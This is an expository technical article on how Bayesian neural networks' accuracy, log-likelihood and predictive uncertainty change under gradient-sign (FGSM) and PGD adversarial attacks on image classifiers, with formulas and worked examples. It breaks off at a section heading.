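# Bayesian predictive uncertainty and accuracy under gradient-sign adversarial attacks on convolutional networks

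## What are Bayesian networks, gradient-sign attacks and predictive uncertainty?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. In the simplest kind, the gradient-sign attack, the attacker calculates in one step whether brightening or darkening each pixel will increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a classifier that keeps a range of plausible settings for its internal parameters, instead of one, and averages their predictions to get its probabilities. Where many settings fit the training data, their predictions should disagree, and the averaged probabilities should be less certain.

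Since 2017, researchers have studied how Bayesian networks respond to gradient-sign attacks. A large enough perturbation will make any classifier inaccurate, but it is an open question whether a Bayesian network that starts to misclassify attacked images also becomes unsure about them. This matters in practice because an operator can send an answer with 35% confidence to a human for checking, but has no sign that an answer with 99% confidence is wrong.

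### Image classifiers and the gradient-sign attack

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters across the whole image, layer upon layer, so a filter that responds to an edge responds to it anywhere in the picture. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

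pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Many of the networks in this literature are small. *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) used a base network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers for MNIST. MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The literature also often uses FashionMNIST, which has images of clothing in the same format, and CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes.

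Training lowers a loss, normally minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, by following the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can use the same machinery the other way round, holding the weights fixed and taking the gradient with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

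x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, w the weights and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε (epsilon).

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the attack's success to networks behaving almost linearly, because many tiny changes add up in a linear model. If a unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, an attack that changes each input by ε shifts the unit's output by ε·m·n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 the output shifts by 3.9, which in a softmax multiplies the odds between two classes by about 50. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

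The first results also showed that a network can be confident in its errors, which is a separate problem from low accuracy. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images and assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

### What a given epsilon means

Epsilon (ε) limits the largest change to any single pixel, a measure of distance called the maximum norm, or ℓ∞ norm. Its value is meaningful only relative to the pixel range. If pixels run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.3 allows a shift of 30% of the full range. If they run from −1 to 1, as in the MNIST experiments of Bradshaw and colleagues, it allows a shift of only 15%, and a reader who compares the two values directly will overrate the second network's robustness by a factor of two. Preprocessing can also change the scale. The CIFAR-10 images in the 2014 experiment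 had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 after preprocessing, so an ε of 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the pixel range.

The usual perturbation size also differs by dataset. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) lists it as 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10. The MNIST value is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 value, but it is tolerable because MNIST pixels are close to binary, ink or no ink, and a person can still read the digit.

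An attacked image has to remain a valid image, so implementations clip the result to the allowed pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. For example, a black pixel that the formula would darken stays black.

### From one step to many

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes a single step of the full allowed size. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, that step is the worst possible perturbation within the limit. A deep network's loss surface is curved, so the worst direction at the original image may no longer be the worst by the end of the step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best attack.

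Projected gradient descent (PGD) repairs this by taking many small steps of size α and measuring the gradient afresh at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(w, xₜ, y)) )

If a step moves the image outside the ε limit, the projection Π brings it back. Under the maximum norm, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε. The number in names such as PGD10 and PGD40 is the number of steps.

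Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They found many local maxima with very similar loss values, and conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their conjecture led researchers to adopt PGD as the usual minimum test for a robustness claim.

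Robust accuracy is the share of attacked test images that the network still classifies correctly, and it depends on the attack used. A robust accuracy of 40% under FGSM means that a single gradient step failed to fool the network on 40% of the images. Another perturbation of the same size might succeed on some of those images, so the worst-case accuracy is at most 40%.

### The posterior and the predictive distribution

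A deterministic network has one fixed set of weights w. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weights before seeing any data, and updates it on the training data D by Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

The result is the posterior. Weights that explain the training data well get more of it. To classify a new image, the network averages the class probabilities over the posterior, which gives the predictive distribution:

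p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a neural network with many thousands or millions of weights, so in practice people compute the sum on the right, using M sampled sets of weights. Every BNN in the experiments therefore relies on an approximation, and the approximations differ a good deal.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most faithful of these methods and needs the most computation. It draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle that slides over the posterior density, and with enough running time the samples become exact. It needs the density only up to a constant factor, which helps because nobody can compute the constant. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report that a single sample can take the equivalent of tens of thousands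 of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised processors. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at networks with a few hundred thousand parameters.

Mean-field variational inference gives up exactness for speed. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, replaced each weight with a bell curve and treated the weights as independent. Each curve has a learned mean and standard deviation, which only doubles the number of parameters. Training balances how well the sampled networks fit the data against how far the curves stray from the prior. The resulting approximation is known to be overconfident. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, explain that the training objective penalises the approximation for covering weights that the true posterior rules out,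 but not for missing weights that the true posterior allows, so the approximation tends to be too narrow.

Function-space variational inference optimises over the functions a network computes instead of its individual weights. This is arguably the more natural target, since predictions depend only on the function, and very different weights can compute nearly the same one. Feng and colleagues treated this method in 2024 as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates in computer vision.

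Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest method to adopt. Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random subset of a layer's units to zero on each pass. If the user leaves it on after training and runs the same image through the network many times, each pass uses a slightly different network, and the average of the outputs approximates a predictive distribution. Li and Gal treat it as a form of variational inference, and it shares that method's tendency to underestimate uncertainty.

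A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, governed by a kernel that measures how similar two inputs are. In the hybrid that Bradshaw and colleagues built, an ordinary CNN with fixed weights extracts features and a Gaussian process replaces the usual final classifier, so only the final stage is Bayesian. With the kernel they chose, similarity falls with distance, so the model should not grow ever more confident far from its training data, as a linear layer with a softmax does. Their output rule also gives every class a small minimum probability, β/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. This limits the penalty for any one image on the log-likelihood measure below. With β at 0.001 and ten classes, the penalty cannot exceed 9.1, while a softmax has no such limit.

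Deep ensembles come from outside the Bayesian tradition. They average the softmax probabilities of several networks trained on the same data with the same architecture but from different random starting weights. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives five as the typical number of networks. Whether this method counts as Bayesian is partly a matter of taste. But when Izmailov and colleagues compared predictive distributions against HMC, deep ensembles came closer to it than standard variational inference did, so it is hard to dismiss ensembles as the less Bayesian of the two.

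### The gradient-sign attack on a Bayesian network

A BNN answers with an average over many sampled networks, so an attacker who wants to break the answer has to attack the average. The correct form of FGSM takes the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(p̄(x), y)), where p̄(x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

The attack first averages the sampled networks' probabilities, then computes the loss from that average, and then takes the gradient. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) instead defines the attack as the sign of the sum of the sampled networks' separate gradients. Feng and colleagues point out that this version is weaker for the usual losses.

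A short calculation shows where the two part ways. Write pₘ for the probability that sampled network m gives to the true class. With the logarithmic loss, the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is

Σₘ (pₘ / Σⱼ pⱼ) · ∇ₓ(−ln pₘ)

This is a weighted sum of the separate gradients, with more weight on the networks that give the true class a higher probability. If one network gives the true class 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the first gets nine times the weight. This makes sense because nearly all the remaining probability on the true class comes from the first network. The plain sum weights both equally, so much of the perturbation is directed at a network that the attack has already fooled. The same substitution turns PGD into its Bayesian form, which recomputes the gradient of the averaged loss at every step.

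All this assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model and its parameters and can draw samples from the posterior. Most work on BNNs adopts this threat model. Feng and colleagues used ten samples at each attack step and a hundred for the network's final prediction. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the perturbation on one network and tries it on another. Transfer attacks are usually weaker, but they are a useful check when a network's own gradients seem too uninformative to guide an attack.

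### Measuring accuracy and uncertainty

Accuracy is the share of images for which the class with the highest probability is correct. Nothing else about the probabilities affects it, so a correct answer at 51% counts the same as one at 99%.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, averaged over images. An image contributes 0.11 if its true class gets a probability of 0.9, 2.3 if it gets 0.1, and 6.9 if it gets 0.001. A uniform guess over K classes gives an NLL of ln K, or 2.30 for ten classes, so a network that scores above 2.30 on MNIST does worse by this measure than one that ignores the image and guesses uniformly. Expected NLL is lowest only when the network reports the true probabilities. This property makes NLL a proper scoring rule, and Valdenegro-Toro notes that accuracy is not one. NLL also changes with the probability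 of the true class even when the top class stays the same, so it can change while accuracy does not.

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the predictive distribution is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Predictive entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. Unlike negative log-likelihood (NLL), it needs no labels, so an operator can compute it on live images. However, it does not measure whether the prediction is correct.

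The entropy of a BNN's averaged prediction is the sum of two parts. The first is the average entropy of the sampled networks' separate predictions. This is the expected data uncertainty, which reflects images that are ambiguous under each network individually. The second part measures how much the networks disagree. This is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights and is formally the mutual information between the label and the weights.

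Suppose there are three classes and three sampled networks:

| Probabilities from the three networks | Total entropy | Expected data uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) from all three | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) from all three | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged prediction, a third for each class, so they have the same total entropy and an NLL of 1.10 whatever the true class is. Only the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty shows whether the three networks make conflicting predictions, as in the first row, or are all uncertain, as in the second. BNNs are used against attacks in the hope that adversarial images will look like the first row. The third row is the most dangerous case because, if the true class is the second,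 the NLL is 3.0, far worse than a uniform guess, and neither kind of uncertainty is high enough to signal the error. A deterministic network has only one set of weights, so its epistemic uncertainty is always zero under this definition.

Calibration asks whether stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each bin:

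ECE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / N) · |acc(Bᵢ) − conf(Bᵢ)|

If 80 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 20 have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.40, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.09. A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, one that assigns 10% to each of ten equally common classes, whatever the input, is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than random guessing.

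In selective prediction, the system gives no answer when the entropy exceeds a threshold, and it is scored only on the answers it gives. Feng and colleagues measure this by average selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the remaining images averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. They average NLL over the same rates. To test whether uncertainty can identify attacked images, they mix equal numbers of clean and attacked images. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one incorrectly, rejecting images at random scores about 50%.

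They give 87.5% as the best possible score in that test and 12.5% as the worst, but those figures treat the accuracy curve as a straight line. When a perfect detector has rejected a fraction r of the images, all of them attacked, its accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r). Averaging this curve gives a maximum score of about 84.7%, and the same correction gives a minimum of about 15.3%. A detector that scores 15% is therefore doing about as badly as possible, because it rejects the clean images first and keeps the attacked ones.

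## How can log-likelihood and accuracy come apart as the perturbation grows?

As the perturbation grows, a single image goes from being classified correctly to being classified incorrectly, and its contribution to accuracy seldom changes after that. Its negative log-likelihood (NLL) has no upper bound and can keep rising, for example from 0.7 just after the prediction flips to 7 at a larger epsilon. The two measures will therefore diverge under a growing attack on any classifier, Bayesian or not, and it matters which measure holds up better.

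On an ordinary deterministic network, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) tends to become very high. Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε for one MNIST image of a 4 and traced the ten logits of a non-convolutional maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The logits moved along straight segments, the wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε, and the predictions became extreme. Once a wrong class is well ahead of the true one, the NLL is roughly the gap between their logits, so it grows linearly when the gap does. At ε = 0.25 in the maximum norm, with pixels from 0 to 1, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST test images with an average confidence of 97.6%. That leaves at most 2.4% for the true class on average, so the average NLL of the mistakes is 3.7 or more, compared with 2.30 for a uniform guess.

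### What "more gracefully" could mean

A claim that uncertainty degrades more gracefully than accuracy could mean at least four things, and a network can satisfy one but not another.

One test is whether the NLL on attacked images stays below ln K, the NLL of a uniform guess over K classes. Bradshaw and colleagues drew this level and the entropy of a uniform distribution as reference lines on their plots for attacked MNIST images. With ten classes, ln K is about 2.30. The predicted class has the highest probability, so if the prediction for an image is correct, the true class has a probability of at least 0.1 and the NLL is at most 2.30. If the prediction is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 0.5 and the NLL is at least 0.69. A wrong prediction therefore scores better than a uniform guess only when its NLL is between 0.69 and 2.30.

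An average over a test set is a less strict test than this. Suppose a network classifies 60% of the attacked images correctly, with an NLL of 0.01 each, and the other 40% incorrectly, with an NLL of 5.0 each. Its average NLL is 2.01, which passes, although it gives the true class a probability of only 0.7% on every mistake. A network with the same accuracy that always gave its top class a probability of 60% and split the rest evenly among the other classes would average 1.55.

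A looser test is whether the Bayesian network's NLL rises more slowly than a deterministic network's. This test is easy to pass because the deterministic network's NLL rises so steeply, and a Bayesian network can pass it even when its NLL is far above ln K.

Another test is whether predictive entropy rises as accuracy falls. Entropy is useful for rejecting answers only if it is also higher on attacked images than on clean ones and stays higher as ε grows.

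The remaining test is calibration, meaning that confidence should fall in step with accuracy. No classifier can fully pass it under a strong enough attack. With ten classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 10%, but an attacker can push accuracy to zero by deliberately causing errors rather than leaving them to chance. The expected calibration error is then at least 0.10, even for a network that predicts a uniform distribution.

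FGSM follows the gradient of the loss, which was the NLL for both kinds of network that Bradshaw and colleagues compared. The attack therefore raises the NLL as fast as a first-order estimate allows, and it lowers accuracy only as a by-product, when another class becomes more probable than the true one. If a Bayesian network's NLL rises only slightly under FGSM, it does so even though the attack directly targets it. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports NLL for its attacked Bayesian networks because the measure reflects both predictive uncertainty and calibration.

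### What averaging guarantees

Averaging gives the NLL some protection that accuracy does not get. Take a prediction that averages M networks, and call each of them a member. If the best member gives the true class a probability of p, the average must give it at least p/M, even if every other member gives it nothing. Taking logarithms:

NLL of the average ≤ NLL of the best member + ln M

This is the equal-weight case of a general bound on Bayesian mixtures. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives the general bound, which has ln(1/w) in place of ln M, where w is the member's weight.

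Suppose an attack has fooled nine members out of ten. Each of the nine assigns the true class a probability of 0.001, and the tenth assigns it 0.9. The average probability is 0.0909, so the NLL is 2.40, against 6.91 for a typical member. The bound is 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41, so this case almost reaches it.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, point out that the averaged prediction can never have a higher NLL than the members have on average, because the logarithmic loss is convex, and that the gap widens as the members disagree more. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) shows that the gap equals the average over members of ln(p̄/pₘ), where p̄ and pₘ are the probabilities that the average and member m give to the true class. In the example, the members have an average NLL of 6.23, and combining them lowers it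 by 3.83.

The prediction is still wrong, and what the operator sees depends on where the nine fooled members place their probability. They might all predict the same wrong class, with the tenth member's remaining 0.1 also on that class. Or each might predict a different wrong class, with the remaining 0.1 split evenly.

| | Nine members agree on one wrong class | Nine members choose nine wrong classes |
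| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the true class | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| NLL | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Highest probability (wrong class) | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.26 | 2.24 |

Accuracy and NLL are identical in the two columns, but an operator would trust the first prediction and reject the second. The last row shows how much the members disagree. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes this disagreement equivalently as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and the mean prediction, where the divergence measures how far one distribution is from another.

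Attacks probably tend to produce the case in the first column. Goodfellow and colleagues used a maxout network to generate adversarial MNIST images and tested them on a shallow softmax classifier. When both networks misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Samples from one posterior should resemble each other more closely than these two networks, which had different architectures.

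Abe and colleagues tested ensembles on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary test images. Almost all of the extra disagreement vanished when they compared images on which the members were individually equally uncertain. Their shifted images came from new collections and from corruptions such as blur, not from an attacker, so the result applies to adversarial attacks only by analogy. Still, it suggests that disagreement provides less independent warning than it appears to in the second column.

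The guarantee also weakens as M grows. With a hundred samples, ln M is 4.61, twice the NLL of a uniform prediction. The limit on the NLL depends on how much of the posterior still gives the true class a high probability. If a share q gives it a probability of at least p, the NLL is at most −ln q − ln p. When p is 0.9, this limit is 2.41 if q is a tenth and 4.71 if q is a hundredth.

### A two-class example

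With two classes and a linear logit, one can follow the whole curve by hand. Let m be the logit of the clean image, signed so that it is positive when the answer is right. FGSM moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, and so lowers the logit by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. For a deterministic network this gives

NLL(ε) = ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. A gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

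In a Bayesian version the weights are uncertain, so the logit has a mean μ and a variance v. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier's output should be the average over the posterior instead of the output at the most probable weights. He proposed a simple approximation to that average, which he described as a moderation of the most probable classifier's outputs. The derivation replaces the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) with Φ(a√(π/8)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The factor √(π/8) gives the two curves the same slope at zero. The average of Φ over a Gaussian has an exact formula, and converting back to the logistic function gives

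p(true class) ≈ σ( μ / √(1 + πv/8) )

With no variance, this is the ordinary prediction. More variance moves the logit towards zero and the probability towards one half, but never changes the logit's sign.

In this example, m = 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 20, with pixels from 0 to 1 and no clipping. The mean logit is 2 − 20ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.1. The table compares the deterministic network with two Bayesian ones. The first has a fixed variance of 7.64, chosen to make the divisor 2. The second has a variance that grows as ε², from zero at ε = 0 to 7.64 at ε = 0.3.

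| ε | Mean logit | NLL, deterministic | NLL, fixed variance | NLL, growing variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 2.13 | 1.31 | 1.55 |
| 0.3 | −4 | 4.02 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | −8 | 8.00 | 4.02 | 2.69 |
| 1.0 | −18 | 18.00 | 9.00 | 3.12 |

All three networks change their predicted class at ε = 0.1, so their accuracy curves are identical, but their NLL curves differ in shape. At ε = 0.3, the NLL is 4.02 for the deterministic network and 2.13 for both Bayesian networks. MacKay's formula slightly underestimates the Bayesian NLL here, since direct numerical averaging gives 2.19. As ε grows further, the NLL of the Bayesian network with fixed variance still rises linearly, at half the deterministic rate, while the NLL of the one with growing variance levels off near 3.49.

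A growing variance is the more natural assumption for a linear model, because the variance of its logit is a quadratic function of the pixels. For large ε, the mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to ε, so their ratio approaches a constant.

In the fixed-variance column, the NLL on the clean image is 0.31 instead of 0.13 because the network assigns a lower probability to the correct class. Lower confidence raises NLL while the prediction is correct but reduces it once the attack makes the prediction wrong. A network that was uncertain about every input would also have a lower NLL on the misclassified images.

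The degradation is clearly graceful by the slope test but not by the level test, because with two classes a wrong answer always has an NLL above ln 2, or 0.69. The entropy test gives the most awkward result. At ε = 0.3, the network with growing variance assigns 88% to the wrong class, the same confidence it had in the right class on the clean image. Its entropy rose from 0.37 to a peak of 0.69 as the image reached the decision boundary, then fell back to 0.37 on the other side. An operator who rejected high-entropy answers would catch the attack at ε = 0.1 but miss it at ε = 0.3, even though the Bayesian NLL there is about half the deterministic one.

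### How fast the uncertainty has to grow

The level at which the NLL settles depends on how fast the logit grows in magnitude relative to its standard deviation. In the example, the moderated logit settles at −3.46, which corresponds to 97% confidence in the wrong class. If the variance grew ten times as fast, the confidence would settle at 75% and the NLL at 1.38.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a result of this form for real network architectures. A ReLU network is one whose units pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise, which covers most CNNs. Earlier work had shown that if one multiplies almost any input by a large enough number, such a network's confidence approaches 100%. Kristiadi and colleagues put a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a two-class ReLU network and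 used MacKay's approximation to show that the confidence now has a ceiling below 100%. If only the last layer is Bayesian, the ceiling is

σ( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) )

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the last layer's mean weight vector and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of its covariance, the variance in the direction about which the posterior is most certain. Nothing in the formula forces the ceiling down to one half. They also proved that this kind of averaging leaves the two-class decision boundary exactly where the trained network had it, a property that Monte Carlo dropout lacks. The boundary in the worked example stays put for the same reason.

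Their experiments show how much the ceiling depends on the approximation. They used the Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there. To get inputs far from the data, they multiplied images of uniform noise by 2,000. On these, a small CNN trained on all ten MNIST digits had an average confidence of 100.0%. Making its last layer Bayesian lowered this only to 99.9%, while a more elaborate version covering all layers lowered it to 55.6%. With a larger CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the last-layer version lowered confidence more, from 98.7% to 17.4%, compared with 61.8% for the all-layer version. The all-layer version also lowered average confidence on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 97.1% to 86.5%.

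These results offer less reassurance about attacks than the title might suggest. The theorems describe what happens as an input moves arbitrarily far from the data, and Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that inputs scaled by 2,000 are no longer images. An FGSM perturbation of 8/255 stays very close to the original photograph, where the theorems don't constrain confidence and their upper bound may be far above the confidence in question. The amount of uncertainty also depends partly on the chosen width of the prior. In their analysis, confidence falls as the width increases, and at zero width the Bayesian network reduces to the ordinary one. They chose the width by rewarding high confidence on held-out data similar to the training data and high entropy on uniform noise. An adversarial image looks nothing like uniform noise, so there is no particular reason to expect a width tuned this way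 to suit it.

### What changes with more classes and with a real attack

With more than two classes, averaging the members' probabilities can give the right prediction even when every member is wrong. Suppose three members each give the true class 0.4 and put the other 0.6 on a different wrong class. The average gives the true class 0.4 and each wrong class 0.2. But averaging can't make a unanimous correct prediction wrong. High variance can also make the average favor the class with the lowest mean logit. If nine classes have a fixed logit of 0.1 and the tenth has a mean of 0 with a very large variance, the tenth takes nearly all the probability in about half of the samples, so its average probability approaches 0.5, the highest of any class.

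No exact formula exists for the average of a softmax over Gaussian logits. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, describe a rough approximation that adds half of each class's variance to its mean logit before applying the softmax. It shows the same effect, since a class with a lower mean can overtake one with a higher mean if its variance is higher. But it exaggerates the effect, because it sometimes also flips a two-class prediction, which exact averaging over Gaussian logits cannot do. The paper starts from this approximation and then recommends replacing the softmax with functions that are easier to average.

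Variance also affects the attack's direction. In the worked example every network received the same perturbation, but in general v depends on the image, as in the formulas of Kristiadi and colleagues. An attacker can therefore lower the moderated logit μ/√(1 + πv/8) by lowering μ or by changing v. While the answer is right, raising v lowers the logit towards zero, so the gradient points partly towards higher uncertainty. Once the answer is wrong, raising v would bring the logit back up towards zero, so the gradient points towards lower uncertainty. FGSM computes its only gradient at the clean image, where the answer is normally right, so it doesn't push towards lower uncertainty. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it does push that way once the answer is wrong. A Bayesian network may therefore look more uncertain under FGSM than under a stronger attack of the same size.

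### Conditions for an ideal network

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, asked what a classifier would need for its uncertainty to cover every attack. They count an input as adversarial only if the network classifies it with a probability above some threshold, for which they suggest 90%. The input must also either lie far from the training data or result from a small perturbation that changes one confident prediction into a different confident prediction.

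They set two conditions. First, the network must share the invariances of the data, so if moving a digit sideways does not change its label, it must not change the output either. Such a network fits every training image with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and in effect does the same for every permitted transformation of those images. Second, epistemic uncertainty must be high everywhere except in small balls around these images. With a threshold of 90%, "high" means above 0.33, the entropy of a 90/10 split.

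The proof for two classes uses the continuity of the network's output, which means that each training image is surrounded by a ball in which the prediction stays correct and confident. Outside these balls, the epistemic uncertainty exceeds 0.33 by assumption. The total entropy is at least as large, so neither class can have a probability above 90%. Every input is therefore either near a training image and correctly classified, or uncertain.

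The theorem limits confident errors but does not guarantee accuracy. Its definition of an adversarial example excludes a wrong answer given with 60% confidence, so an ideal network could misclassify every attacked image at that confidence and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the balls. An FGSM perturbation of 0.1 on MNIST could easily leave a small ball, because it changes as many as 784 pixels and can have a Euclidean length of up to 2.8.

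The harder objection is that the condition on uncertainty nearly assumes the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that theirs is not an existence proof and that uncertainty may grow too slowly in some architectures. They suspect a link between how quickly a network's output can change and how quickly its uncertainty must rise. The two-class example has the same problem, where the logit and its standard deviation grow together.

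The invariance condition excludes trivial solutions. A lookup table that classified its training images and rejected everything else would never be confidently wrong, but it would be useless. A radial basis function (RBF) network is fairly close to this extreme because its confidence is high only near learned centres. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST at ε = 0.25 on 0-to-1 pixels. It misclassified 55.4% of the images, but its average confidence in the mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Its top confidence can fall below 10% because its outputs need not sum to one. The network fails gracefully, but it generalises poorly because RBF units are not invariant to any significant transformation.

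### Near-ideal inference, and the holes in dropout

Gal and Smith built a synthetic version of MNIST to see whether a real network could approximate the theory's conditions. They trained a generative model that compresses digits into two coordinates, kept the digits 0, 1 and 4, and generated 5,000 training images from a distribution whose density they could calculate. A small Bayesian CNN, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), was more uncertain where the density was lower, as the theory requires.

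They then attacked it and a deterministic network with a momentum-based iterative attack, which is stronger than FGSM. The perturbation limits were 0.1 and 0.2, presumably for pixel values from 0 to 1. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

| Network | ε | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
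| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| Deterministic | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| Deterministic | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

The deterministic network behaved much like the two-class example. Its entropy was high at ε = 0.1, when about half of the labels had changed, and had collapsed by ε = 0.2, when nearly all had. The HMC network's entropy kept rising and reached 0.59, a little over half of the three-class maximum of 1.10, so the network was noticeably unsure but far from a uniform guess.

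There are two reasons to be cautious about the HMC figures. Random noise changed far more of the HMC network's labels than the deterministic network's, which partly explains why the attack looks no better than noise. The attack also used one new posterior sample for each gradient, whereas the stronger method averages many samples at each step, so the 14% and 32% figures probably underestimate what an attacker could do.

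Dropout was worse than HMC at assigning high uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary MNIST, Gal and Smith decoded a grid of points in the two-coordinate space into images and compared the two methods' epistemic uncertainty on them. The two were correlated, but dropout had "holes", regions far from the training data where its uncertainty was zero while HMC's was not. An attacker can find these holes without gradients by querying the network across the grid and picking the points farthest from the data that still have low uncertainty. The resulting images look like garbage, yet the network classified 76% of them with a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a one-step gradient attack. The sample was only 15 images, so the difference between the rates means little, but a single hole would be enough to violate the condition on uncertainty.

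Averaging several dropout networks trained from different random starts filled some of the holes. On MNIST, under the momentum attack, using four networks instead of one reduced the share of changed labels from 37% to 26% at ε = 0.1, but only from 91% to 79% at ε = 0.175. Gal and Smith also tested whether epistemic uncertainty could distinguish attacked images from clean ones, using a larger CNN on photographs of cats and dogs and a gradient attack at ε = 0.2 in the maximum norm. Measured by the area under the detection curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one dropout network scored 0.63 and an ensemble of five scored 0.77. On the images where the attack had succeeded, which an operator most needs to catch, the scores were 0.61 and 0.74.

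## What did the first experiments find?

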